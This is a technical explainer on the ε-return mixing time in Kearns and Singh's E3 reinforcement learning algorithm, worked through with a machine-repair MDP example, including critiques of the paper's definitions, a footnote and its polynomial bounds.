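# The ε-return mixing time in the E3 reinforcement learning algorithm

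## Learning to act in an unknown environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. The ε-return mixing time is the number of steps a fixed rule for choosing actions needs before its average reward comes close, and stays close, to its long-run average, whatever state it starts from. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it for their algorithm E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), published in 1998. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives the full proof that an agent in an unknown environment can earn nearly as much reward per step as the best rule whose mixing time is at most T, and that the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with T.

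An agent that learns by trial will sometimes choose bad actions. Over a very long run these mistakes hardly affect its average reward, as when a poor first thousand steps are averaged over a million. This holds only if the environment lets the agent get back to high-reward states. If it cannot get back, it is much less clear whether a guarantee stated in mixing times is useful.

### States, actions and returns

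The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with N states and k actions. At each step the agent picks an action and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent also collects a reward at each step. Kearns and Singh attach the reward to the state and let it vary randomly around a mean between 0 and a maximum, Rmax. They add that their results also hold under the more common convention, in which the reward depends on both the state and the action.

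A policy specifies which action to take in each state. An MDP with only 20 states and 2 actions has 2²⁰ policies, a little over a million, so a learner can't simply try them all and keep the best.

In the repair example, a machine has a working state W that pays 1 per step and a broken state B that pays 0. In W the agent can be careful, which keeps the machine in W, or careless, which still pays 1 for that step but moves the machine to B at the next. In B, either action returns the machine to W with probability p and otherwise leaves it broken. Only two policies really differ, always careful and always careless.

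To compare policies one needs a measure of what they earn. The T-step return of a policy π from a starting state i is the expected reward per step over the first T steps,

$$U^{\pi}(i,T)=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+R_2+\dots+R_T\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step t. As T grows this approaches a limit, the long-run average return $U^{\pi}(i)$. Suppose a policy collects nothing for two steps while it walks to a state that pays 1, and then stays there. Its 4-step return is 0.5, its 200-step return is 0.99, and its long-run average return is 1. The two lost steps have vanished from the limit.

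In the repair example, with p above 0, the careful policy has a long-run average return of 1. This holds from B as well, because someone eventually fixes the machine and the agent never breaks it again. The careless policy alternates between one step in W, with a reward of 1, and an average of 1/p steps in B, with no reward. Its long-run average return is therefore 1/(1 + 1/p), or p/(1 + p), which is 1/2 when p = 1 and 1/11, about 0.09, when p = 0.1.

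The main alternative to averaging is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The discounted return is the expected value of $R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots$, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it is delayed by ten steps and about 0.005 if it is delayed by fifty. An agent that maximizes discounted return in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps here.

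How much early mistakes matter depends on whether return is averaged or discounted. Suppose an agent earns 0 for its first 1,000 steps while it learns and 1 on every step after that. Its average over 100,000 steps is 0.99 and still rising towards 1. Under discounting with γ = 0.99, its total is about 0.004, compared with 100 for a perfect agent. Kearns and Singh note that an agent can recover from its "youthful mistakes" under the average but not under the discounted sum. For the discounted case, they therefore require only that, after a polynomial number of steps, the agent has a near-optimal policy from the state it has reached.

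That comparison has a hidden premise, which is that after its 1,000 bad steps the agent is still in a position to earn 1.

### Where a policy settles

Once the agent fixes a policy, the MDP becomes a random process on the states. Some states are recurrent, meaning that an agent starting from one is certain to return to it. The rest are transient, and the agent eventually leaves them for good. Recurrent states fall into sets that the agent never leaves once it is inside. The long-run average return is the average reward over whichever set the agent ends up in, and the steps it took to get there do not affect it.

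Which states recur depends on the policy. In the repair example with p above 0, B is transient under the careful policy and recurring under the careless one. But *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) points out that the recurring states are the same for every policy that gives each action some chance in each state. An agent that keeps trying every action in every state therefore has the same recurring states however rarely it experiments.

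An MDP is unichain if every policy settles into a single set of recurring states. It is multichain if some policy has several such sets, in which case the starting state or chance can determine which one the policy ends up in. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The repair example is both unichain and communicating when p is above 0.

An MDP can be communicating without being unichain, and unichain without being communicating. An MDP with two rooms and two actions, stay and cross, is communicating because the agent can always cross. It is also multichain, because the policy of always staying has two separate sets of recurring states, one per room. This does not harm an agent in the worse room, since it can leave. If the rooms are instead joined by a one-way door, and every action in the first room has some chance of taking the agent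 through it, the MDP is unichain because all policies end in the second room. It is not communicating, because the agent cannot return. The agent again loses nothing by going through the door, because no policy could have kept it in the first room forever.

Harm comes from traps, which are sets of states that the agent cannot leave and in which the best long-run return is lower than it was before entry. A state that the agent cannot leave is not a trap if it gives the maximum reward. If p = 0 in the repair example, nobody ever fixes the machine, so no policy leads from B back to W. B is then a trap, because the best long-run return is 1 from W and 0 from B. The MDP is also multichain, because the careful policy has two sets of recurring states, {W} and {B}. Any policy that is careless with some probability at each step, say one in a thousand, breaks the machine after about a thousand steps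 on average and then stays in B.

Learning theorists usually express the damage as regret, the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected over the same time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. With p = 0, an agent that is careless on its first step has a regret of 999 after 1,000 steps and 999,999 after a million. Its average reward goes to 0 whatever it does later.

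Communicating MDPs have no traps, since the agent can always travel back. Unichain MDPs have none either. If some inescapable set gave less reward than the agent could get by staying out of it, then a policy could collect the higher reward outside the set and act arbitrarily inside it. That policy would have two separate sets of recurring states, which is impossible in a unichain MDP.

Much recent work assumes the somewhat looser condition that the MDP is weakly communicating, which allows extra states that are transient under every policy. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) explain that an agent can always undo its mistakes in communicating and weakly communicating MDPs, but in other MDPs it may commit itself irrevocably to a worse long-run regime. For example, an agent might descend a steep slope and be unable to climb back up. They think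 the weakly communicating condition fails in essentially any real system where some decisions are irrevocable, which seems right and makes these convenient classes seem rather narrow.

The word "ergodic" has different meanings in the original papers. Kearns and Singh call a policy ergodic if it has a well-defined stationary distribution, that is, fixed long-run proportions of time in each state, and they describe unichain MDPs as those in which every policy is ergodic. Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, use the word only for MDPs in which every policy can reach any state from any other. For p above 0, the repair example meets Kearns and Singh's condition but not Bartlett and Tewari's, because a careful agent never returns to B. The meaning of "multichain" also varies. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), on MDPs with added constraints, uses it for the general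 class that contains all the others.

### One run, with no reset

In Kearns and Singh's setting, the agent does not initially know the transition probabilities or the rewards. At each step it observes its current state, takes an action, and then observes the reward and the next state. Kearns and Singh acknowledge two limits. The agent must be able to observe the state, which is often impractical, and the number of states must be small enough for it to gather statistics on each one.

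The agent must follow "one unbroken chain of experience", as Kakade (2003) puts it in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. It can't reset to a starting state or practice in a simulator. Kakade ranks this as the most challenging setting. The generative model is at the other extreme. It is a simulator that returns a sample reward and next state for any state and action the learner asks about. An intermediate model lets the agent reset to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, but otherwise the agent continues from wherever its actions take it.

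The repair example with p = 0 shows how much the learner's form of access to the MDP matters. A learner with a generative model can query the careless action in W and observe the next state, B, without breaking anything. A learner with a reset breaks the machine but can start again, having lost one attempt. A learner in a single run also finds out what the careless action does, but can no longer use that knowledge because the machine stays broken. A reset therefore serves much the same purpose as assuming that the MDP is communicating, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) treats both as forms of the assumption that all errors are recoverable.

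In a single run, the agent also has no separate practice period. Kearns and Singh's guarantee for average reward covers the reward the agent actually collects, including during exploration, so producing a good policy at the end isn't enough.

This setting remains difficult. In *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) observe that most finite analyses of average reward assume either ergodicity or a simulator. They present what they describe as the first finite bounds for finding a near-optimal policy from one trajectory in weakly communicating MDPs, a class that excludes MDPs with traps.

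### What was known before 1998

Most of the theory available to Kearns and Singh concerned the limit of infinite time. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state, and the estimates converge to the true values if the agent visits every state infinitely often. Other researchers, including Jalali and Ferguson in 1989 and Gullapalli and Barto in 1994, proved convergence under similar conditions for agents that estimate a model of the MDP and plan with it.

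Results like these do not bound how long learning takes, so they are compatible with an agent that earns nothing for its first billion steps. They also do not show how the agent can keep visiting every state while still earning a decent reward. In an MDP with a trap, it may not be able to keep visiting every state at all. If p = 0, for example, an agent that has been careless once never visits W again.

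Finite bounds existed for easier versions of the problem. Kearns and Singh considered the work of Claude-Nicolas Fiechter the closest in spirit to E3. In Fiechter (1994), *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, every sequence of experiments starts in the same fixed state, and the learner can reset to end the current sequence and begin another. The learner must output a policy whose discounted return from that state is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiechter's algorithm meets this criterion in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, the largest reward and the discounting horizon. The criterion ignores rewards earned during learning. Fiechter (1997), *Expected Mistake Bound Model for On-Line Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reset. Strehl and Littman, who surveyed such definitions in 2005, describe the setup as trials of constant length from a fixed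 start state.

At least one finite result also existed for the single run, though Kearns and Singh don't mention it. The reading list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons with a tight analysis of exploration in 1993, but only for deterministic MDPs, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Trying each action once in each state is then enough to learn what it does. With random transitions, the agent has to try each action many times and find its way back to the same state for each new sample.

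E3 works in general MDPs in a single run, with bounds polynomial in N, 1/ε, 1/δ, Rmax and a time T. Under discounting, T is easy to choose because rewards much beyond 1/(1 − γ) steps contribute little. An undiscounted average has no such cut-off, and one policy's average reward may take ten steps to approach its long-run value while another's takes ten million. Kearns and Singh therefore based T on the policies' ε-return mixing times, which measure how long each policy's expected average reward takes to get within ε of its long-run value and stay there.

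## How Kearns and Singh define the ε-return mixing time

Suppose an agent can choose between two policies. The slow policy walks for 1,000 steps without reward, then reaches a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. The fast policy stays put and receives 0.5 per step. The slow policy's average reward is still 0 after 1,000 steps, equals the fast policy's at 2,000, and reaches 0.9 by 10,000. The agent should prefer the fast policy if it has 1,500 steps and the slow one if it has 10,000.

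Kearns and Singh call such policies "simply incomparable" over a finite time. They therefore expect a learner to do nearly as well as the slow policy only after a number of steps comparable to what the slow policy needs to approach its long-run return.

Kearns and Singh give the example of a process with two states and a single action. One state gives no reward and leads, with probability Δ at each step, to a state that gives reward R forever. Because there is only one action, any learner needs 1/Δ steps on average to reach the reward. In the repair example, a machine that starts out broken follows the same process under the careful policy, with Δ = p and R = 1.

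### The two definitions

Definition 5 in the 2002 paper applies to policies with a single stationary distribution, so that the long-run average return $U^{\pi}$ is the same from every starting state. The ε-return mixing time of such a policy π is the smallest T such that

$$\left|U^{\pi}(i,T')-U^{\pi}\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }T'\ge T\text{ and all states }i.$$

The condition covers every later time T′ because an average can equal its limit at one time and then move away from it. Take a policy that alternates between a state with reward 0 and a state with reward 1. Its long-run return is 0.5, and so is its 2-step return from either state. But its 3-step return is 1/3 or 2/3, depending on where it starts. The error is zero for even T′ and 1/(2T′) for odd T′, which is about 0.17 at three steps and 0.1 at five. With ε = 0.1 the return mixing time is therefore 4.

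Because the definition uses an absolute value, a starting state whose average return is too high counts as much as one whose average return is too low. The condition must also hold "for all states i", including states the policy would never enter unless it started there.

The mixing time is a property of one policy in one MDP, so different policies in the same MDP can have different mixing times. It does not depend on what the agent knows. An agent with a perfect model of the environment, following the same policy, would have to wait just as long for its average return to settle.

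Definition 6 turns the mixing time into a benchmark. For a given T and ε, Kearns and Singh write $\Pi_M^{T,\varepsilon}$ for the class of policies in the MDP M whose ε-return mixing time is at most T, and $\mathrm{opt}(\Pi_M^{T,\varepsilon})$ for the best long-run return in that class. The learner has to come within ε of this benchmark in polynomial time, whatever T is. If T is at least the mixing time of the policy with the best long-run return of all, the benchmark is simply the optimal return. (For multichain MDPs they compare each starting state with its own long-run return and judge a policy by its worst state.)

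A larger T admits more policies, so the benchmark can only rise as T grows. It doesn't have to rise smoothly.

### The repair example with p = 0.01

With p = 0.01, a broken machine stays broken for 100 steps on average. Suppose the agent starts in B and follows the careful policy. The machine is still broken at step t with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}$, and each broken step costs a reward of 1. The T-step return therefore falls short of the long-run return of 1 by

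$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-p)^{t-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^{T}}{pT}.$$

Once T reaches several hundred, this is very nearly 100/T. It is just above 0.1 at 999 steps and just below 0.1 at 1,000, so the careful policy's return mixing time is 1,000 at ε = 0.1. Kearns and Singh put the mixing time of their own two-state process "on the order of 1/Δ", which is right if ε is a fixed constant. With ε included, the mixing time is roughly R/(Δε).

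The shortfall from W is zero at every T. An agent that starts in W and follows the careful policy never reaches B, so the mixing time of 1,000 comes entirely from a breakdown that the careful policy never causes. If the definition considered only W, the mixing time would be 1.

It makes sense to include B because a learner that is still exploring may well break the machine, and then it matters how fast the careful policy recovers (with p = 0, it never would). But including B weakens another part of the argument. Kearns and Singh reason that a learner can't be expected to approach a policy's return in many fewer than T steps, because the policy itself may take about T steps to get there. In the repair example, this holds when the policy starts in B but not when it starts in W.

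Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, describe definitions that take the maximum over starting states as conservative. When they estimate return mixing times for agents that play a sequence of Atari games, they average over starting states sampled from the policy's own run. For the careful policy, starting in W, this would give 1 instead of 1,000. The average measures how long it takes to evaluate a policy that is already running, but the maximum seems safer for a learner that may end up anywhere.

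The careless policy mixes much faster. Its long-run return is 1/101, or about 0.0099. From W it collects 1 on the first step and then almost nothing, so its T-step return exceeds the long-run return by about 0.98/T, which is 0.109 at nine steps and 0.098 at ten. From B the error is never more than 0.01. The policy's return mixing time is therefore 10.

For every T from 10 to 999, the class in Definition 6 therefore contains the careless policy but not the careful one. The benchmark is 0.0099 over this range and jumps to 1 at T = 1,000. Below T = 1,000, even an agent that earns nothing meets the guarantee, because 0 is within 0.1 of 0.0099.

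This result is odd given the motivation for the definition. The slow and fast policies at the start of this section were incomparable because the better one depended on the time available. Here the careful policy earns at least as much as the careless one from either state over any number of steps. Definition 6 excludes it when T is below 1,000 only because its return takes longer to settle after a bad start.

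### Comparison with the standard mixing time

The standard mixing time ignores rewards. It is the number of steps until the distribution over states comes within some distance of the policy's stationary distribution, from the worst starting state. The distance is commonly total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of states. Riemer and colleagues give 1/4 as the conventional threshold.

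Under the careful policy, the stationary distribution puts all its probability on W. If the machine starts in B, the distance from the stationary distribution after $t$ steps is the probability that the machine is still broken, $0.99^{t}$. This distance falls below 1/4 after 138 steps and below 0.1 after 230.

Kearns and Singh describe their notion as weaker than the standard one because it requires only the return to settle. In this example, however, it gives 1,000 steps, while the standard notion gives 138 or 230. The return settles more slowly here because it is an average over all the steps so far. After 230 steps the machine works with probability 0.90, but the agent has spent about 90 of those steps with a broken machine, so its average reward is only 0.61. The standard notion depends only on the current distribution over states, while the average still includes those 90 steps, and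 their effect shrinks only as more steps are added.

The gap between the two mixing times widens as ε shrinks. When ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the standard mixing time rises from 230 to 459, and the return mixing time rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Levin and Peres prove in their textbook on Markov chains that the time to reach a distance ε is at most $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ times the time to reach 1/4, a bound that *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also uses. The standard mixing time therefore grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε, while the return mixing time can grow in proportion to 1/ε.

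The ε-return mixing time can also be much smaller than the standard mixing time. Kearns and Singh mention a policy that quickly reaches a group of states with the same reward but takes a long time to spread out within the group. If all the states in an MDP have reward 1, every policy has a return mixing time of 1, no matter how slowly it moves between them.

The alternating policy has a return mixing time of 4, but its standard mixing time is infinite. After any number of steps the agent is in one particular state with probability 1, while the stationary distribution gives each state probability 1/2, so the distance between the two distributions is always 1/2. The standard mixing time is infinite for any policy that cycles in this way. Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, give this as one reason to avoid bounds that depend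 on the standard mixing time.

Lemma 1 in the paper by Kearns and Singh connects the two notions. Let T be the smallest number of steps after which the probability of being in each state stays within ε/(N·Rmax) of its stationary value, from any start. Then the ε-return mixing time is at most

$$\frac{3\,T\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Kearns and Singh omit the proof, which is short. Over the first T steps, the total reward can differ from its long-run value by at most T·Rmax, which adds at most T·Rmax/T′ to the error in the average over T′ steps. After that, the absolute errors in the N state probabilities add up to at most ε/Rmax. Since the positive and negative errors cancel, at most half of that much probability can move from the lowest-reward state to the highest-reward one, so the expected reward per step is off by at most ε/2. The two errors together are at most ε once T′ reaches 2T·Rmax/ε,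 which is slightly better than the lemma requires.

For the careful policy, the lemma needs each probability to be within 0.05, which takes 299 steps and gives a bound of 8,970 steps on the ε-return mixing time. The true value is 1,000. "Weaker" is therefore fair if it means that a policy that mixes in the standard sense also mixes in the return sense, with at most a polynomial increase in mixing time in 1/ε and Rmax, but misleading if it suggests that the ε-return mixing time is smaller than the standard one.

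### What the parameter measures

A policy's bias explains the 1,000 more directly. The bias h(i) of a state i is the total reward the policy collects from i beyond what it would have collected at its long-run average rate. It equals the limit of $T\,U^{\pi}(i,T)-T\,U^{\pi}$ as T grows. For policies that cycle, this difference keeps oscillating, so Wang and colleagues take the limit of its running average instead.

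Under the careful policy, h(W) = 0 because a run from W always earns exactly the long-run rate. From B, the agent earns no reward for 100 steps on average, so h(B) = −100. The bias span, which is the difference between the largest and smallest bias, is therefore 100.

The excess from a state is the excess on the first step plus the expected excess from wherever that step leads:

$$h(i)=R(i)-U^{\pi}+\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_1)\right],$$

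where R(i) is the mean reward in state i and $s_1$ is the state after one step. Now expand $h(s_1)$ in the same way, and continue for T steps. The rewards add up to T times the T-step return, and the long-run averages add up to $T\,U^{\pi}$. Rearranging and dividing by T gives

$$U^{\pi}(i,T)-U^{\pi}=\frac{h(i)-\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_T)\right]}{T},$$

where $s_T$ is the state after T steps. Chow and Qin (2014), in *Weighted Difference Approximation of Value Functions for Slow-Discounting Markov Decision Processes*, write the same identity for an optimal policy.

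The numerator never exceeds the bias span, so the error is at most ε once T reaches the span divided by ε. The ε-return mixing time is therefore at most that number, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 for the careful policy, whose span is 100, and 10 for the careless policy, whose span is 0.99. Both bounds equal the true mixing times. The alternating policy has a span of 0.5, which gives a bound of 5, while its true mixing time is 4.

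For small enough ε, the return mixing time is within a factor of about two of the bias span divided by ε, at least for policies that don't cycle. As such a policy approaches its stationary distribution, the expected bias of its current state goes to zero, and the error approaches h(i)/T. The return mixing time is then close to the largest absolute value of the bias, divided by ε. Since the bias averages to zero over the stationary distribution, its largest absolute value is between half the span and the full span.

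The ε-return mixing time therefore depends on both a one-time loss of reward and the tolerance ε. In the repair example, a bad start loses 100 units of reward once, and it takes 1,000 steps for that loss to average 0.1 per step. The chain itself is not especially slow, since the largest standard mixing time of any policy is 138 steps. Wang and colleagues find that, with rewards between 0 and 1, this time is always greater than the bias span of an optimal policy, which is 100 here. Much of the later work on regret uses the span directly, without dividing it by ε.

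### The footnote about ε and ε/2

To leave room for error in the E3 proof, the lemma that bounds the loss from planning with an estimated model covers policies whose ε/2-return mixing time is at most T, while the main theorem uses the ε-return mixing time. In a footnote, Kearns and Singh dismiss the difference, saying that the two mixing times are "linearly related by standard eigenvalue arguments".

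Eigenvalue arguments do work for the standard mixing time, because the distance to the stationary distribution shrinks geometrically. They don't work for returns in general. Take a state that pays 0.9 and leads, with probability 0.001 per step, to an absorbing state that pays 1. The long-run return is 1. From the state that pays 0.9, the shortfall is

$$\frac{0.1\left(1-0.999^{T}\right)}{0.001\,T}.$$

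The shortfall is exactly 0.1 at T = 1 and decreases as T grows, so the mixing time at ε = 0.1 is 1. It doesn't fall to 0.05 until T = 1,595, so the mixing time at ε = 0.05 is 1,595.

The ratio has no upper limit. If the probability of moving on is one in a million, the mixing time is still 1 at ε = 0.1 but about 1.6 million at ε = 0.05. The footnote would hold if the constant of proportionality could depend on the MDP, but then the bound would no longer be a fixed polynomial in T, which is the point of the theorem. By the bias identity, halving ε roughly doubles the return mixing time once ε is small. The footnote fails when ε is so large that the initial shortfall is already within ε.

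Halving the allowed error doesn't necessarily double the measured return mixing time. Riemer and colleagues extrapolate from their Atari experiments to a common set-up with six games and 50 million steps between switches. They estimate a return mixing time of about 5 billion steps for a 10% error in the average reward and about 15 billion for a 5% error. Their procedure follows individual runs, so chance fluctuations add to the error and may account for part of the threefold rise.

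The mismatch also makes the main theorem slightly wrong as written. Suppose the state with reward 0.9 instead gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0.1 the benchmark for T = 1 is 1, so the theorem guarantees an actual average reward above 0.9, with a failure probability δ as small as one likes, after a number of steps that doesn't depend on how rarely the agent moves on. If it moves on rarely enough, it will almost certainly spend all of those steps in the first state. Its average reward there is at most 0.9 with probability at least 0.1, however many steps it takes. The guarantee therefore fails for δ = 0.01, and no algorithm could meet it because the agent has no choice of actions.

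The theorem is easy to repair by stating it for the class of policies whose ε/2-return mixing time is at most T, which makes conversion unnecessary. A policy in that class loses at most ε/2 per step to its slow start, which leaves the other ε/2 for the learner's mistakes and bad luck. The proof already works this way, and the description of E3 takes the ε/2-mixing time as its input. Only the meaning of T changes. In the example, T goes from 1 to 1,595, which better reflects how long the agent has to wait.

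A manuscript of the paper by Kearns and Singh, dated January 1998, has the same footnote, Definitions 5 and 6, Lemma 1 and extension to multichain MDPs as the journal version, so the footnote is not a slip that entered late in the journal's editing. These parts differ only cosmetically, such as in the order of T and ε in the name of the policy class. The journal received its version in March 1999 and accepted a revision in October 2001. The manuscript's date is doubtful because it cites a paper due to appear in 1999, so the matching text is weak evidence of how the definition read in 1998.

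## Why E3's bounds grow with the mixing time

E3 plans T steps at a time, where T is the largest return mixing time a benchmark policy may have. Kearns and Singh first describe the algorithm for an agent that knows T and the benchmark return U*, and later remove both assumptions.

### The algorithm

The agent records the rewards it receives in each state and how often each action leads to each next state. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there m_known times, which is enough to trust the estimates. In any other state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. Each wandering step adds a trial in a state that is not yet known, so the whole run has at most N·k·m_known wandering steps.

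When the agent reaches a known state, it plans with a partial model. The model contains the known states, with their estimated rewards and transitions, and one extra state that represents all the other states. Any transition out of the known states leads to this extra state, which gives zero reward and has no exit. Real rewards are never negative, so a plan's expected return in the real MDP is at least as high as in an exact version of this model.

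The agent computes an exploitation plan, which maximizes the T-step return in the model, and an exploration plan, which is meant to reach the extra state within T steps. It computes both by value iteration, working backwards from the last of the T steps and choosing for each state the action with the highest expected total from there on. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, so each plan is a table with an action for every state and every step.

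If the exploitation plan earns at least U* − ε/2 in the model, the agent follows it for T steps. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan for T steps. Whenever it enters an unknown state, it drops the plan and returns to balanced wandering.

To find the exploration plan, Kearns and Singh give the extra state a reward of Rmax and every other state a reward of 0. This maximizes the expected time spent in the extra state rather than the chance of reaching it. With T = 1,000, a plan that arrives at once with probability 0.01 spends 10 steps there on average, so it gets a higher expected reward than a plan that is certain to arrive but only for the last 5 steps. A small change, giving the reward only at the end of the block, corrects this.

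In the repair example with p = 0.01, the agent starts in W and alternates between the careful and careless actions, since it always picks the one it has tried less. Each careless action leads to about 100 steps in B, so the agent collects trials in B much faster than in W, and B becomes known first. The agent's model in B then consists of B and the extra state, which stands for W. In this model, the exploitation plan earns nothing, while the exploration plan reaches the extra state within 1,000 steps with probability 0.99996. The agent waits for the repair and resumes its trials in W. Once W is also known, nothing is left to explore, and the agent exploits.

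### The Simulation Lemma

Small errors in the model matter more in longer plans. Suppose the model gives the careful action a 0.001 chance of breaking the machine when the true chance is zero. The model then predicts a breakdown with probability 0.01 over 10 steps and 0.63 over 1,000 steps.

The Simulation Lemma states how accurate the model has to be. If every estimated transition probability and mean reward is within α of its true value, with α on the order of

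$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,R_{\max}}\right)^{2},$$

then the T-step return of a policy in the model is within ε of its true T-step return, from every starting state.

To prove this, Kearns and Singh separate rare transitions, whose true probability is at most β, from the rest. Each state has at most N rare transitions, so the chance of taking one is at most βN at each step and βNT within T steps. In the estimated model, the chance within T steps is at most (α + β)NT. The average reward per step on any path is at most Rmax, so the paths with a rare transition can change the return by at most (α + 2β)·N·T·Rmax.

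The other transitions have probability above β. An error of α in such a probability is a relative error of at most α/β, and over T steps these errors compound to roughly Tα/β. A smaller β reduces the error from rare transitions but increases the error from the others. Setting β = √α balances the two, and the total error is then at most a constant times √α·N·T·Rmax. This total stays below ε if √α is a small enough multiple of ε/(N·T·Rmax), which gives the square in the lemma.

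Kearns and Singh state the lemma only for policies whose ε/2-return mixing time is at most T, but this argument does not use that restriction. This matters because E3's plans change with the number of steps left and may not have a mixing time. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, later proved a version that drops the restriction and needs an accuracy of only ε/(N·T·Rmax), without the square.

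### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

The agent's model is incomplete, so the agent needs some assurance that it isn't missing a much better policy. The Explore or Exploit Lemma provides this. For any set of known states S, any starting state in S and any α between 0 and 1, either some policy has a T-step return, counting only rewards inside S, within α of the best possible in the whole MDP, or some policy leaves S within T steps with probability at least α/Rmax.

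The proof divides the possible paths of the best T-step policy in the whole MDP into those that stay in S and those that leave. The paths that stay have the same probabilities and rewards in the partial model. If the policy's return in the model is more than α below its true return, the paths that leave must account for more than α of the true return. Each of these paths earns at most Rmax per step, so their total probability is above α/Rmax.

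In the repair example, when only B is known, the best 1,000-step return from B is 0.9 in the real MDP and 0 in the model. The lemma therefore guarantees a policy that leaves B within 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.9, though the actual probability, as above, is almost 1.

E3 makes progress because a block of T steps either earns nearly the best T-step return or has a reasonable chance of adding a trial in a state that isn't known yet, and the number of these trials is limited.

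### Where mixing comes in

Both lemmas compare T-step returns, while the benchmark is a long-run return, and the mixing time connects the two. If a policy has an ε-return mixing time of at most T, then its T-step return from every starting state is at least its long-run return minus ε. The best T-step plan has at least as high a T-step return as this policy. So a plan that is near-optimal for T steps has a T-step return close to or above the benchmark from every starting state.

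The proof uses mixing nowhere else, and it uses only the half of the definition that keeps the return from being too low. A return that is too high early on does not affect E3's guarantee. The careless policy's mixing time of 10, for instance, comes entirely from its high early return in W.

The requirement that this hold from every starting state is essential, because a plan for T steps ignores everything that happens afterwards. Suppose E3 knows both states of the repair example. On the last step of a block, an agent in W receives a reward of 1 whichever action it takes, and the damage from carelessness comes in the next block, so value iteration gives the actions equal value. If the implementation breaks this tie by choosing the careless action, the agent breaks the machine at the end of every block and nearly always starts the next one in B.

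With that bad tie-break, the agent's average reward depends on T as follows.

| T | Average reward | Benchmark at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1 |

This makes the low benchmark for small T look less odd. An agent that plans 10 steps at a time may earn almost nothing here, even with a perfect model, and the loss falls to 0.1 per step only with blocks of 1,000 steps. But the benchmark is still far too low at T = 500, where the agent earns 0.80 even with the worst tie-break.

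The error terms in E3's proof don't quite add up, although the problem is minor. A policy whose ε/2-return mixing time is T may earn only U* − ε/2 over a block. The lemma, used with α = ε/2, allows a further loss of ε/2 before it guarantees any chance of exploring. The exploitation plan can therefore miss the threshold of U* − ε/2 when exploration is also unlikely to succeed. Lowering the threshold to U* − 3ε/4 and setting α = ε/8, with a correspondingly smaller simulation error, leaves room for all the losses and changes only the constants.

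### Adding up the steps

The number of trials comes from the Simulation Lemma. Estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² trials, and α is itself a square, so the ratio N·T·Rmax/ε appears to the fourth power:

$$m_{\text{known}}=O\!\left(\left(\frac{N\,T\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{4}\mathrm{Var}_{\max}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here Var_max is the largest variance of the reward in any state. The formula can't be quite right as written. In an MDP with fixed rewards, such as the repair example, Var_max is 0, so the formula gives zero trials, but the agent still has to estimate the transition probabilities. The Var_max factor should therefore never be smaller than some constant.

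An exploration attempt succeeds with probability at least ε/(2Rmax), and each success adds at least one wandering step. Kearns and Singh treat the number of actions k as a constant, so the agent needs on the order of N·m_known wandering steps. This takes about (Rmax/ε)·N·m_known attempts, times a logarithmic factor that makes it very likely that enough of them succeed. Each attempt takes up to T steps.

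The agent also has to make up for the reward it loses while exploring. Exploration may earn nothing, so the agent needs about Rmax/ε times as many exploitation blocks as exploration attempts before the average comes within ε of the benchmark. The total number of steps is

$$O\!\left(N\,T\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}\;m_{\text{known}}\right).$$

Substituting m_known gives a bound that grows as N⁵T⁵Rmax⁶/ε⁶, ignoring the variance and logarithmic factors. Four of the five powers of T come from the accuracy required of the model, and the fifth comes from the length of each exploration attempt. Making up for lost reward multiplies the length of the run by Rmax/ε but adds no power of T.

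In the repair example, with N = 2, T = 1,000, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ratio N·T·Rmax/ε is 20,000. Its fourth power is 1.6 × 10¹⁷, which is the number of trials of each action in each state, before constants and logarithms. An agent that took a million steps per second would need about 5,000 years for that many steps. The constants make things worse, since the proof needs √α to be about ε/(12·N·T·Rmax), which multiplies the number of trials by roughly another 20,000. (E3's input is really the ε/2-return mixing time, which is 2,000 here and adds a factor of 16.)

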